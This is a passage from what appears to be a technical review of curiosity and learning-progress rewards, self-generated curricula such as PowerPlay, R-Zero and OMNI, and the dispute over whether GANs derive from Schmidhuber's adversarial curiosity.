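- **Handwritten digits.** An image of 0 always led to the same image, while an image of 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. AMA needed about 400, and EDT kept favouring the random images.
- **A three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit.** In one version a wall showed random pixels, and in another standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph. LPM visited 1,434 and 1,340 places in these versions, more than any rival. Without noise, EDT was slightly ahead, with 1,276 places to LPM's 1,269.
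- **The car in the valley.** LPM's coverage fell from 76.5% to 67.0% when the noise was available, the smallest fall of any method. Without noise, four rivals covered more.
- **Three Atari games, with and without random photographs on idle actions.** LPM had the highest score in four of the six cases. Noise cost it 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and made almost no difference in Ms. Pac-Man. EME, the best method in Space Invaders without noise, lost its entire score when noise was added.
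- **Montezuma's Revenge.** LPM made progress within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

LPM led consistently in noisy environments, though some of its leads were small. In the car test with noise, it scored 6 points higher than disagreement, but its own results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across runs. Without noise, several simpler rewards did at least as well as LPM, which fits the practical position.

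#### Testing the whole history with one subtraction

Bhaskara and Wang's own reward addresses the computation needed to test a model on everything it has seen. They start with how much each update reduces the error over the agent's entire history, much as Schmidhuber proposed, and add up these reductions over the agent's life without discounting. Most of the terms cancel. If the error on an observation is 7 at first, then 4, then 2 at the end of training, the reductions of 3 and 2 add up to 7 − 2. The agent can therefore receive the whole amount at once, as the current error minus the final error.

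The final error is not available in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The critic trains on the error that remains just after each update. It only has to learn how predictable a situation is, which is easier than learning what will happen. On the noisy half of the grid, its estimate came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps. The agent's final error on the learnable half was 1.86, the lowest in the comparison, though a version given the true noise level reached 1.74.

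The agent may leave a pattern too soon if the pattern takes many visits to learn. One update barely reduces the error on such a pattern, so the critic's estimate may be nearly as high as the current error, as it is for noise. The grid's patterns were easy enough that this did not prevent learning.

### Gradient-momentum coupling

Blad and colleagues argue that learning progress has never had an agreed definition, and that researchers have instead measured it in various ways, mostly through prediction error. A network's error can stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly, or rise before it falls. An agent rewarded for falling error would get no reward during the flat stretch, even if the network were changing in ways that made the later drop possible.

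Their alternative, gradient-momentum coupling (GMC), looks at the network's weights. Each training example has a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change it calls for in every weight. Momentum is a running average of recent gradients. If successive examples push a weight by +1 each time, its momentum approaches 1. If noise pushes it by +1 and −1 at random, its momentum stays near 0. The reward for an example is

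r = (1/√d) · Σ |gᵢ · mᵢ / sᵢ|,

where d is the number of weights, gᵢ the example's gradient for weight i, mᵢ the momentum from earlier examples, and sᵢ a scale that keeps a few weights with large gradients from dominating. An example scores highly when it affects weights that are already moving steadily. The absolute value means that it can push with the movement or against it.

#### Fixed and changing labels

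Blad and colleagues first tested GMC on image classification, where the agent's only choice was which kind of image to study next. They sorted ten classes of image into groups of one, two, three and four classes, and gave each image a random label from its own group. In one condition, each image kept its label, so the network could memorise it. In the other, the label changed every time the image appeared, so up to 75% of the labels in a group were unpredictable.

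The table gives the area under the curve of average loss during training, relative to choosing images at random. Lower values are better. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs.

| Reward | Fixed labels, MNIST | Fixed labels, CIFAR-10 | Changing labels, MNIST | Changing labels, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| Recent change in error | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
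| GMC | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

When the labels changed, prediction error drew the agent to the noisiest group and slowed learning. GMC avoided this but did no better than random choice. When the labels were fixed, prediction error did at least as well as GMC. The test therefore shows that GMC resists noise, but gives little evidence that it speeds up learning.

GMC did choose sensibly in one case, a group of images that was easy at first but hard to master. GMC favoured the group briefly while the error on it was falling fast, turned to other groups, and returned when little progress remained to be made on them. Selection by prediction error favoured the group only after its error had become the largest.

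GMC rewards memorising the fixed random labels because doing so steadily changes the weights, but this memorisation earns no compression progress, just as memorising random digits earns none. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that GMC does not separate useful learning from memorisation.

#### Turning on the spot

The more persuasive result comes from a navigation task with two, three, four or six rooms. The agent has to open doors and earns its only reward by reaching a goal in the last room. It sees only a small area in front of it, so turning reveals things it could not have predicted, even if nothing in the room is random.

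Blad and colleagues kept ICM's networks and changed only the reward calculated from them, replacing prediction error with GMC. With three and four rooms, both versions beat an agent with no intrinsic reward, and GMC did better than prediction error. With six rooms, the agent rewarded for prediction error lost almost all of its advantage and spent most of its steps turning, while the GMC agent still solved the task. Each result is an average over 50 runs.

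These experiments do not test the argument about flat stretches in the error. In the image tests, GMC and the recent change in error favoured the groups in the same order, so the tests did not distinguish between the two measures. Blad and colleagues left LPM out of the comparison because its extra network would have changed more than the reward.

### Cost, variance, delay and the share of noise

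The computation required has become a weaker reason to avoid measuring progress. In the navigation task, the plain agent ran at about 3,000 steps a second, ICM at 2,600, and ICM with GMC at 2,500. LPM needs one extra network. These methods are practical to run because they approximate progress on the current observation or on the weights. Re-encoding a whole history still takes a lot of computation.

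Variance is harder to avoid, because progress is a small difference between two noisy numbers. On Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the fall in error after a single training step was so unreliable that the agent using it did worse than one moving at random. LPM, the critic and GMC all reduce the noise by averaging over experience, but averaging delays the signal. GMC's momentum covers roughly the last thousand training batches, and LPM gives no reward until its queue is full. Prediction error and RND provide a usable signal as soon as a new frame arrives.

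Whether the delay is worth it depends on the share of noise. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that surprisal equals information gain on average in a deterministic world that the agent can observe completely, so measuring progress there adds variance and delay for little benefit. But a partial view can create the same trap without any randomness, as the turning agent shows. Robots and software agents rarely see everything that determines what happens next, which favours measured progress outside simple games.

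A decisive comparison would test every reward on the same agent, with the same computing time, and raise the share of unpredictable observations in steps from zero. It would include random exploration, patterns that take many visits to learn, and separate scores for the task and the world model. The practical position would be supported if RND or disagreement still performed best at the levels of noise found in real tasks. At least one environment should also be small enough to calculate compression progress over the whole history. None of the experiments described here included that reward, so they cannot show which of the signals that are easier to compute comes closest to it, or whether coming closer makes an agent explore better.

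## Letting an agent invent its own problems

A maze or an Atari game contains only so much to learn. Once an agent has learned it, even a perfect measure of compression progress gives it no reward, and somebody has to supply a new environment. An agent that invented its own problems could keep learning. It might try to stack three blocks, then four, then four with its eyes shut, even though no person had thought of these tasks.

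The hard part is picking problems that the agent cannot solve yet but soon could. *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (2012) points out that human teachers generally do not know which problems these are. A learner that has generalised from earlier tasks may already be able to solve one that its teacher considers new. On this view, the learner should use curiosity to choose its own problems as well as its observations.

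### PowerPlay

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, turned this view into an algorithm. PowerPlay keeps a solver, which may be a program or a neural network, and a list of the tasks that the solver has learned. Each task has an input that identifies it and a procedure for checking success. It may also limit the solver's running time or size. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Generate a candidate program that proposes a new task and a change to the solver.
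2. Check that the old solver fails the new task, that the changed solver succeeds at it, and that the changed solver still succeeds at every earlier task.
3. If all of this holds, add the task to the list and keep the changed solver. Otherwise discard both and try another candidate.

The search tries candidates that need less computation first. In one version, a program of L bits gets a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of a total time limit, and the limit doubles whenever no candidate succeeds. With a limit of 4,096 steps, a 5-bit program may run for 128 steps and a 10-bit program for 4. Inventing the task, changing the solver and checking the result must all fit into that time, so the first task and modified solver to pass tend to be simple to describe and quick to check.

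Schmidhuber argues that searching for a task and its solution together is often faster than searching for a solution to a given task, because the search can pick an easy task.

#### The acceptance test

Suppose the solver begins with no arithmetic at all, and the search proposes the following pairs in turn.

| New task and change to the solver | Result |
|---|---|
| Add 2 and 3, with a new addition routine | Accepted |
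| Add 4 and 7, with no important change | Rejected, because the old solver can already do it |
| Multiply 3 by 50, by overwriting the addition routine | Rejected, because the new solver can no longer add 2 and 3 |
| Multiply 3 by 50, by adding up fifty 3s | Accepted |
| Multiply 3 by 50 with at most ten additions, by adding up three 50s | Accepted |

The third row shows how the test prevents forgetting. An ordinary neural network might forget addition while learning multiplication, but PowerPlay rejects any change that causes such a loss.

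In the last row, the task is an old problem with a tighter limit on additions. The old solver exceeds that limit, so the faster method counts as a new skill. A task can also require a shorter solver, for instance one in which two skills share code. Such tasks bring PowerPlay closest to compression progress, because the agent gains by finding a simpler way to do what it could already do. A designer can require a minimum saving so that the list does not fill up with tiny improvements.

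The guarantee against forgetting takes more computation as the list grows. If PowerPlay retests everything, accepting the thousandth task takes 999 retests, and building the whole list takes 499,500, even if every candidate passes first time. PowerPlay can reduce this by recording which parts of the solver each task uses. A change to a part that only 20 tasks use then needs 20 retests. Because the search favours pairs that are quick to check, it favours changes that leave most of the solver unchanged, so the solver tends to divide into modules.

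Retesting is harder in the real world, where a robot cannot recreate the exact conditions of an earlier success. The strict version of PowerPlay therefore replays the recorded observations and checks that the solver still responds with the same actions. A looser version adds the solver's length to its weighted running times, subtracts a reward for each solved task, and accepts any change that lowers this total by a set minimum. With equal weights, a change that adds 10 units of length and saves 40 steps would count as an improvement. This version lets the solver forget a skill if it gains enough elsewhere.

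Schmidhuber describes PowerPlay as a greedy but feasible version of his theory. His ideal agent would plan for the largest total progress over its life, while PowerPlay takes the easiest next step and may put off hard, valuable problems for a long time. It could give each trivial new task its own unused part of the solver, though he expects this to end once storage runs short and the solver has to reuse code. He also accepts that self-made tasks may not help the agent with tasks that people set, and could even slow it down.

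### 340 tasks in eight hours

In *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) began with a network that labelled points in a square as 0 or 1. Each new task was to flip the network's label for some point while keeping all the earlier labels. About half the search time went into simplifying the network. At first a straight line separated the two labels, but the boundary grew more curved as tasks accumulated.

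The system got steadily harder problems this way, but their labels were arbitrary, so the network could pass the acceptance test by memorising them. PowerPlay's pressure to simplify discourages memorisation but doesn't rule it out.

In the second experiment, a recurrent network with 1,120 connections moved a small window over a photograph of the city of Lugano. In each task, the network received a particular input and had to move the window, halt, and finish in a particular internal state. In one eight-hour run on an ordinary PC, the system learned 340 tasks it had invented. Only 67 were new skills, with action sequences of up to 27 steps. The other 273 made the network simpler or more efficient.

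The network typically used about 600 connections for a task. The search changed between one and fifteen weights at a time, but the changes that produced a new skill altered only 2.9 weights on average. This fits the prediction that PowerPlay would favour small changes affecting few old tasks.

The experiments do not show that the skills were useful, because a task's goal could be whatever internal state the network halted in, and Srivastava and colleagues set no tasks from outside. They left open whether a network that had invented its own tasks would then learn tasks set by a person faster.

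### One learner sets problems for another

Later systems mostly replaced PowerPlay's search with a second learner that proposes the problems, an arrangement with a forerunner in Schmidhuber's betting modules of 1997. In 2017 Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced asymmetric self-play for navigation and control tasks. One copy of the agent, called Alice, does something, and another copy, Bob, has to repeat it or undo it. Alice's reward is proportional to

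max(0, t_Bob − t_Alice),

where t is the number of steps each takes. If Alice opens a door in 5 steps and Bob needs 12 to close it, she earns 7 units. If Bob also needs only 5, she earns nothing. Her own steps count against her, so she does best with the simplest task that Bob still finds hard. After this practice, agents needed fewer attempts to learn tasks with an external reward.

POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues published in 2019, generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It makes random changes to existing courses and keeps a new one only if a walker's score on it falls between a lower and an upper limit, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy. It gives priority to courses that differ from earlier ones, and it tests walkers from one course on another. POET produced walkers that could complete courses the same training method could not solve from scratch.

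Both rules measure how difficult a problem is now, which takes less computation than finding out how much the agent would learn from it.

### Language models that write their own exercises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, applied this approach to a language model that both writes and solves problems about Python programs. Each problem consists of a program, its input and its output, with one of the three hidden. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples and also works on further ones. A Python interpreter checks the answers. The system also runs each proposed program twice and discards it if the outputs differ, which removes most programs with random output.

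The model receives a reward of 1 − s for proposing a problem that it solves in a fraction s of its attempts, or no reward if s is 0 or 1. One success in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875, and four successes give 0.5. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest problems that the model can solve at all, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours moderate difficulty.

The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size trained on human-made problems. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points, and a 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2.

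Most of the improvement came from practice on problems with reliable answers rather than from learning to pose good problems. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.8 before training and 46.8 after Zhao and colleagues trained it with the full method. When they trained it only to solve problems, and not to propose them, it scored 45.4, a gain of 5.6 points compared with the full method's 7.

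Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, dispensed with the interpreter. A model called the Challenger writes mathematics problems, and a separate copy, the Solver, answers each one ten times. The system treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger earns

1 − 2|p − 1/2|,

less a penalty for repeating similar questions. Agreement of 50% earns the full reward of 1, 70% earns 0.6, and complete agreement earns nothing. The Solver then trains on problems with between three and seven matching answers out of ten.

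A model with 4 billion parameters improved from 42.6 to 49.9 on an average of seven mathematics tests, and from 26.3 to 31.2 on tests of general reasoning. When the Challenger, which sets the problems, was left untrained, the mathematics average reached only 45.0, so training the Challenger accounted for about two-thirds of the mathematics gain.

R-Zero's rule has a weakness like the noisy-TV problem. If a badly worded question has two defensible answers, the Solver's answers may split evenly between them, and the Challenger then gets the same reward as for a good problem. The interpreter in *Absolute Zero* protects against this, but it restricts the model to problems a computer can check.

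Later systems have extended the method to agents that use tools. In *Agent0*, two agents start from the same language model and improve by competing. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains one model to write questions that another answers with a search engine. As the second model improves, the first receives less reward for simple questions, which pushes it towards questions that take several steps of searching.

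### MAGELLAN: predicting progress from the wording of a goal

None of these rules measures learning progress itself. If a solver gets a problem right half the time, it may be about to master the problem or it may never improve. To tell these cases apart, an agent has to track its success over time, which becomes impractical when it has thousands of goals. Testing each of 10,000 goals ten times would take 100,000 attempts, and the results would soon be out of date.

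An agent could instead update its estimate for a goal only when it practises that goal, but it would then miss how practising one goal affects related ones. For example, learning to water carrots may also make it better at watering potatoes. Researchers have dealt with this by grouping similar goals by hand, which takes expert knowledge and ignores any learning that carries over between groups.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, had a language model learn these relationships. The model reads a goal and predicts the agent's probability of success. It trains on the outcomes of recent attempts, and because it represents similar goals in similar ways, each outcome also changes its predictions for related goals. The system keeps older versions of the predictor, and estimates absolute learning progress as

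|current predicted success − earlier predicted success|.

If predicted success at a goal rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the goal's score is 0.2. A fall from 0.5 to 0.3 gives the same score, so the agent also returns to goals that it is forgetting. The agent picks some goals at random and the rest in proportion to their scores. The random share falls from 100% at first to 20% by the end.

Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text-based world whose goals fall into hidden families based on common sense. The agent mastered every goal, while earlier methods failed unless experts had grouped the goals. MAGELLAN also predicted success on goals the agent had never tried, which helped it adapt when new ones appeared. The designers supplied all the goals, but a system that invented its own could use the same kind of predictor to decide which to practise.

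The score is based on past results, so it has the same weakness as rewards for reducing error. A goal that needs long practice before the first success scores nothing until then.

### Should people's interests decide?

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, argue that learning progress is not enough to identify worthwhile problems, however well an agent measures it. A household robot could make real progress forever by arranging the silverware in slightly different ways. They also expect any fixed formula for interestingness to fail, because an agent that maximises it will find ways to score well without doing anything worthwhile.

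OMNI instead uses a language model to pick out interesting tasks, because the model may have learned from human writing a standard of interestingness that nobody can state as a formula. OMNI first weights each task by recent learning progress. It then prompts the model with what the agent can already do, to predict which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. OMNI multiplies the weight of every task the model labels boring by 0.001.

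One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues combined 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If the agent were making equal progress on the interesting and boring tasks and none on the hard ones, learning progress alone would direct 14% of its practice to the interesting tasks. With a perfect judge, OMNI would direct more than 99% to them. In Crafter and two other environments, OMNI did better than either learning progress alone or random choice.

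The Crafter test somewhat favours human judgement, because the researchers decided in advance which tasks were interesting. It shows that a language model can recognise a distinction people make, and that an agent benefits when others grade it by that distinction.

The objection also applies less to compression progress than to success rates measured task by task. A compressor that already encodes how to collect six pieces of wood needs few extra bits for seven, so learning to collect seven yields little compression progress. MAGELLAN's predictor could have a similar effect by raising its estimate for seven as soon as the agent mastered six. But the computer-generated sequence that Looks discussed shows that compression progress does not remove the problem entirely.

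*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the approach to an unlimited supply of tasks. A language model writes each new task and its environment as code. A model then compares the task with the most similar ones in an archive and classifies it as interesting if it is different enough from them.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt that it will keep working. People and machines have different knowledge and learn in different ways, so a task that a person would learn from may not teach a machine anything. A language model also has no special access to what it is about to learn, and assesses a task for itself the same way it would for any other learner. They expect its assessments to be least reliable in fields that people have not explored, which is where an open-ended learner would eventually need them.

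Their reply is strongest if the aim is to go beyond human knowledge. For an agent that people will use, human interests are part of the aim, and progress on tasks that nobody cares about wastes computing time. It is also possible to combine the two criteria, as OMNI does.

### Does a self-made curriculum keep going?

R-Zero's improvement did not last. Huang and colleagues found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters did best after the first round of training and then got worse. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds before its score dropped sharply. The training labels were the Solver's most common answers, and as the problems became harder, the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

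Wrong labels explained only part of the decline. In a separate check, the smallest model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were still correct, while the largest kept improving until only 48.8% were. Huang and colleagues suspect that models also lose variety when they train only on their own output.

That loss can be hard to see. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the problems stop varying in useful ways early in training, but that the usual measures of variety, which compare wording, do not detect this. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes how problems that look different can require the same reasoning, such as working out how long two taps take to fill a bath and how long two painters take to paint a wall. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a systematic study in which collapse was the normal outcome unless the system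 both filtered its training data and tied its rewards to something outside the model.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in much longer runs. They used a fixed set of 3,323 theorems written in the formal language Lean. For each theorem that the Solver had not proved, a second model, the Conjecturer, wrote a simpler related one. When its reward depended only on how rarely the Solver succeeded, the Conjecturer increasingly wrote long, artificial statements. More than 80% of them ended in several alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original theorems.

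To fix this, they added a third model, the Guide, which scored each new problem for its clarity and its relevance to the unsolved theorem. The Conjecturer's reward was this score multiplied by 1 − s, or zero if the problem was unsolved or among the easiest 30%. The full system's estimated long-run success rate was 7% higher than that of the best ordinary reinforcement learning method. After 6.3 million attempts, its 7-billion-parameter Solver had proved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each.

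This result, measured by a score that does not depend on human taste, supports OMNI's claim that a language model can judge which problems are worth practising. It does not answer Herrmann and Schmidhuber's objection about unexplored fields, because the theorems came from school and undergraduate mathematics. The Guide also needed human help, as Bailey and colleagues repeatedly read the generated problems and revised its instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

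Their comparison also shows why counting the self-made problems an agent solves is a poor measure of progress. Without the Guide, the Conjecturer produced far more problems that the Solver could solve, yet the Solver proved fewer of the original theorems. The length of PowerPlay's task list has the same limitation, since the list grows with every accepted task, whether or not the task is useful for anything else.

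*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) proposes a more direct criterion, that the learnable information in the problems must increase from round to round. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) derives a test of this kind from minimum description length. Once the learnable information runs out, further training behaves like self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own output. These measures are again about compression, because they test whether new data still contain regularities that the learner has not captured.

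A convincing demonstration would also need hard problems that the generator never sees, with answers checked independently. Bailey and colleagues' Conjecturer worked from the same theorems that were used to measure its success, so it might not have helped much with any others. Given the same computing time, the self-made curriculum should keep improving the score after a fixed generator and a set of human-written problems have stopped doing so. The solver should also keep its earlier skills. The Guide has delayed the plateau but has not removed it. The curve that Bailey and colleagues fitted to their results levels off at 67.1%, which would leave about a third of the theorems unproved however long the training continued.

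## Adversarial curiosity and the dispute over who invented GANs

Alice and Bob, like R-Zero's Challenger and Solver, improve by competing, with one learner rewarded when the other does badly. Schmidhuber had already based curiosity on such a contest in 1990. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, then a doctoral student at the University of Montreal, and seven colleagues used a contest between two neural networks to generate images. They called the method a generative adversarial network (GAN), and it made Goodfellow famous. Schmidhuber (2019) argues that a GAN is an application of his 1990 system.

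The dispute mixes three questions that have different answers: whether a GAN is mathematically a special case of the older system, whether Goodfellow and his colleagues drew on Schmidhuber's work, and who deserves credit for what.

### Three games between networks

Schmidhuber compares the 1990 curiosity system, a 1991 method called predictability minimization, and GANs. All three are minimax games, in which one network trains to maximize a quantity that the other trains to minimize. In the table, the first network is the one that maximizes, and E stands for an average.

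| | Adversarial curiosity (1990) | Predictability minimization (1991) | GAN (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | A controller receives observations h and outputs an action a | An encoder receives data and outputs a code with units y₁, y₂ and so on | A generator receives random numbers z and outputs a sample G(z) |
| Second network | A world model receives h and a, and outputs a prediction M(h, a) of the next observation o | Predictors each receive all the units but one, and output a prediction Pᵢ of the missing unit yᵢ | A discriminator receives a real or generated sample x, and outputs the probability D(x) that it is real |
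| Disputed quantity | E‖M(h, a) − o‖² | E Σ (Pᵢ − yᵢ)² | −E[ln D(x)] for real samples, − E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))] for generated ones |
| Equilibrium | The controller stays where the error cannot fall further | The units are statistically independent | Generated samples have the same distribution as real ones |

In adversarial curiosity, the world model reduces its prediction error by gradient descent. The controller must learn how a different action would have changed that error, but the environment provides no gradient for this. The controller can learn from the reward by trial and error, or from gradients passed back through the world model, which serves as a differentiable substitute for the environment. If the world model can learn everything, the error falls to zero and the reward no longer favors any action. If it can't, the controller keeps choosing actions that lead to unpredictable noise,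 which is known as the noisy-TV problem.

Predictability minimization instead aims to find a code without redundancy. Suppose each image shows a bar that is horizontal or vertical and on the left or the right, with all four combinations equally common. The code has two units that range from 0 to 1. If both record the bar's orientation, each predicts the other perfectly and the total squared error is 0. If one records orientation and the other position, the best prediction for either is 0.5, so the error is 0.25 per unit and 0.5 in total. The encoder tries to increase this error, so it does better by recording two independent facts. It trains on the gradient of the predictors' error with the sign reversed. This gradient reaches each unit directly, because the unit's value is a prediction target, and also through the predictors that take the unit as an input.

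In a GAN, the generator's gradient starts at the discriminator's output, passes back through the discriminator to the pixels of the generated image, and continues into the generator's weights. The generator never receives a real image, so it learns about real images only through this gradient.

### How a GAN learns a distribution

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues proved that the best discriminator for a given generator outputs

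D*(x) = p_data(x) / [p_data(x) + p_g(x)],

where p_data and p_g are the probabilities of x among real and generated samples. Suppose the real samples are tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and the generator starts with 50% heads. The best discriminator gives heads a probability of 0.9/1.4 ≈ 0.64 of being real, and tails 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17. Heads pass for real more easily, so the generator shifts towards heads. When it reaches 90%, both probabilities are 1/2 and it can gain nothing by changing. The discriminator's average code length for the label "real" or "generated" has meanwhile risen from 0.85 bits to 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss.

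More generally, if the discriminator is always optimal, the generator minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions. This divergence is a symmetric variant of the Kullback-Leibler divergence and is zero only when the distributions are equal.

The proof that training reaches this point requires the discriminator to catch up before each small change in the generator's distribution. If the generator in the example trained fully against the first discriminator, it would produce only heads. The next discriminator would rate heads at 0.47 and tails at 1, and the generator would switch to only tails. Goodfellow and colleagues warn of a similar collapse if the generator trains too far ahead of the discriminator. They also concede, as does Goodfellow (2017) in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, that the proofs do not apply to real networks, where training adjusts weights rather than probabilities.

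Practical GANs also differ from the theory in how the generator is trained. An untrained generator's samples are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, which leaves the generator almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training the generator to maximise ln D(G(z)) instead of minimising ln(1 − D(G(z))). If the discriminator gives a sample a 0.001 probability of being real, the change makes the gradient about a thousand times larger. The equilibrium stays the same, but the generator's gain is no longer exactly the discriminator's loss.

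### Turning a curious agent into a GAN

In Schmidhuber's reduction, the controller becomes the generator and the world model becomes the discriminator. The environment returns 1 if the controller's output is in a given set, such as a collection of photographs, and 0 otherwise. The world model predicts this value, and its prediction error is the controller's reward.

Some of the changes only restrict the 1990 system. A curious agent normally acts many times in a row, but a generator acts once, so each episode is a single step. The generator receives random numbers instead of observations, which also fits the older design, because Schmidhuber describes its controller as generating a probability distribution over outputs.

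The contest between controller and world model is almost the same in a GAN. If the environment returns 0 and the error is surprisal rather than squared error, the controller's reward is −ln(1 − D(G(z))), which is exactly the generator's part of the GAN objective. The gradients are simpler in a GAN. A curious agent's action usually changes both what happens next and what the world model predicts, so a gradient that treats the outcome as fixed misses part of the action's effect. In a GAN, the correct label for a generated sample is always 0, so the gradient through the discriminator captures the whole effect.

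The real samples are harder to fit in. A generator that starts from noise will practically never produce a photograph in the set, so the answer is 0 every time. The world model soon predicts 0 for everything, its error vanishes, and the controller gets no more reward. A GAN avoids this by also training the discriminator on real images. The term for these images in the objective does not depend on the generator, so adding it keeps the game zero-sum. But a 1990-style world model learns from the results of the controller's actions, and none of those actions produces the real images.

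Labelling samples by whether they belong to a set is also unsuitable for matching a distribution. With the biased coin, heads and tails both belong to the set of real outcomes, so the environment outputs 1 for either. The world model learns this immediately, and the controller gets no signal favouring 90% heads over 50%. A GAN labels samples by their origin, so heads is labelled 1 if it came from the real coin and 0 if it came from the generator. For photographs, the two rules nearly always give the same label, because a generated image almost never exactly duplicates a stored one. But the proof that the generator learns the right proportions relies on labelling by origin.

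An environment can supply what is missing by tossing a fair coin at each step. On heads, the world model sees a real sample and the answer is 1, and on tails, it sees the controller's output and the answer is 0. The world model must see only the sample, because it could tell the two cases apart if it also had access to the controller's output. Its average surprisal is then exactly half the GAN quantity, and the controller receives the same amount as reward.

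So Schmidhuber is right about the zero-sum GAN if "environment" can include an arrangement like this one. That is a rather generous definition. A GAN learns a distribution almost entirely because of how that environment is designed, which the rule about membership in a set does not specify on its own. The reduction also does not cover the generator's usual training objective.

Even if GANs derive from adversarial curiosity, their success is not evidence for the theory of compression progress. At a GAN's equilibrium, the discriminator can only guess, and the generator is still rewarded for an error that further learning cannot reduce. That is the desired result when generating images, but for an explorer it would be the noisy TV problem again. A reward for compression progress would be zero at that point, because the discriminator has stopped improving. Schmidhuber's switch to rewarding improvement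 in 1991 also ended the zero-sum game, since the controller was then rewarded when the world model learned.

### The argument over predictability minimization

The dispute began with predictability minimization (PM), the 1991 method. Goodfellow and colleagues submitted their GAN paper to the 2014 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS). In the published reviews, one reviewer called the basic ideas "quite interesting and appealing" and asked how they related to PM. A GAN turns independent random numbers into samples with a complicated distribution, whereas PM turns such data into independent units. The reviewer asked whether the new system should perhaps be called "inverse PM", but did not mention adversarial curiosity. The reviewer also thought the paper might not yet be strong enough for the conference, which accepted it anyway.

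Goodfellow and colleagues replied that the earlier competition was "more qualitative than formal", with a separate objective for each network. Their published paper calls predictability minimization the most relevant earlier work on competing networks, and names three differences:

- Competition is all that trains a GAN. In predictability minimization it is an addition that keeps the units independent while they do some other job.
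- A GAN's generator produces a rich output, such as an image, that the other network takes as its input. The older method compares two single numbers.
- A GAN is a minimax game, which ends at a saddle point. The older method minimises an objective function.

Schmidhuber's 2019 paper rightly corrects the last of these. The encoder raises the same prediction error that the predictors lower, so a solution is a saddle point. This remains true if the encoder must also keep enough information to reconstruct its input. The reconstruction term does not depend on the predictors, so it can be included in the objective they share with the encoder without changing what they do. Similarly, the term for real samples in a GAN's shared objective does not affect the generator.

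The claim about competition is also too broad. In the bars example, competition alone, with no other task, produces a code that distinguishes all four images. Only the middle difference on the list holds, and it is substantial. Predictability minimization produces codes, not images, and none of its networks classifies samples as real or fake. Even the name "inverse PM" implies that the data have moved from one end of the system to the other.

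*Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, a tutorial Goodfellow gave at NIPS in Barcelona on 4 December 2016, made the disagreement public. About an hour in, Schmidhuber challenged him from the audience over the earlier work. In a reply written the following March and reproduced on Stack Exchange, Goodfellow identified Schmidhuber as the 2014 reviewer. He said Schmidhuber was not exactly claiming credit for GANs but thought the paper on predictability minimization had received too little acknowledgement. Goodfellow saw no significant connection between the two methods. He said he had never minded acknowledging related methods, such as noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a model to distinguish data from noise produced by a fixed source.

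Goodfellow had also asked the organisers whether a committee could judge if his paper treated Schmidhuber unfairly, and learned that no such process existed. The two men intended to write a joint paper on the similarities and differences if they could agree on them, but Schmidhuber published the 2019 paper alone.

### Did Goodfellow draw on the earlier work?

Goodfellow describes the invention in an interview with Bauman (2025), *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*. At a leaving party in Montreal in 2014, about two weeks before the conference deadline, fellow students asked him for help with an image generator. They wanted to check its output by comparing the statistics of every group of three pixels in real and generated photographs. Even a 1,000-pixel image has about 166 million such groups. Goodfellow suggested that a second network could learn which features to check. His friends objected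 that training one network was hard enough. He went home, adapted code from an earlier paper, and generated recognisable handwritten digits that same night.

This is his own account, given eleven years later, and he adds that everyone involved had worked on generative models for years. Still, nothing in the story requires knowledge of adversarial curiosity or predictability minimization, and people who knew neither could also arrive at the idea. On the Stack Exchange page, Olli Niemitalo, who was not a neural network researcher, reproduces a blog post he wrote in 2010 about filling in the missing part of a photograph. A network that minimised its average error would paint a missing patch of lawn in one flat green. Niemitalo proposed training a classifier to tell original patches from generated ones while the generator learned to fool it. He had described a version for sound in an online chat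 in 2006. He never built either version, and he doubts that Goodfellow had heard of them. Schmidhuber dates GANs to "2010-2014", a range that includes the year of Niemitalo's post.

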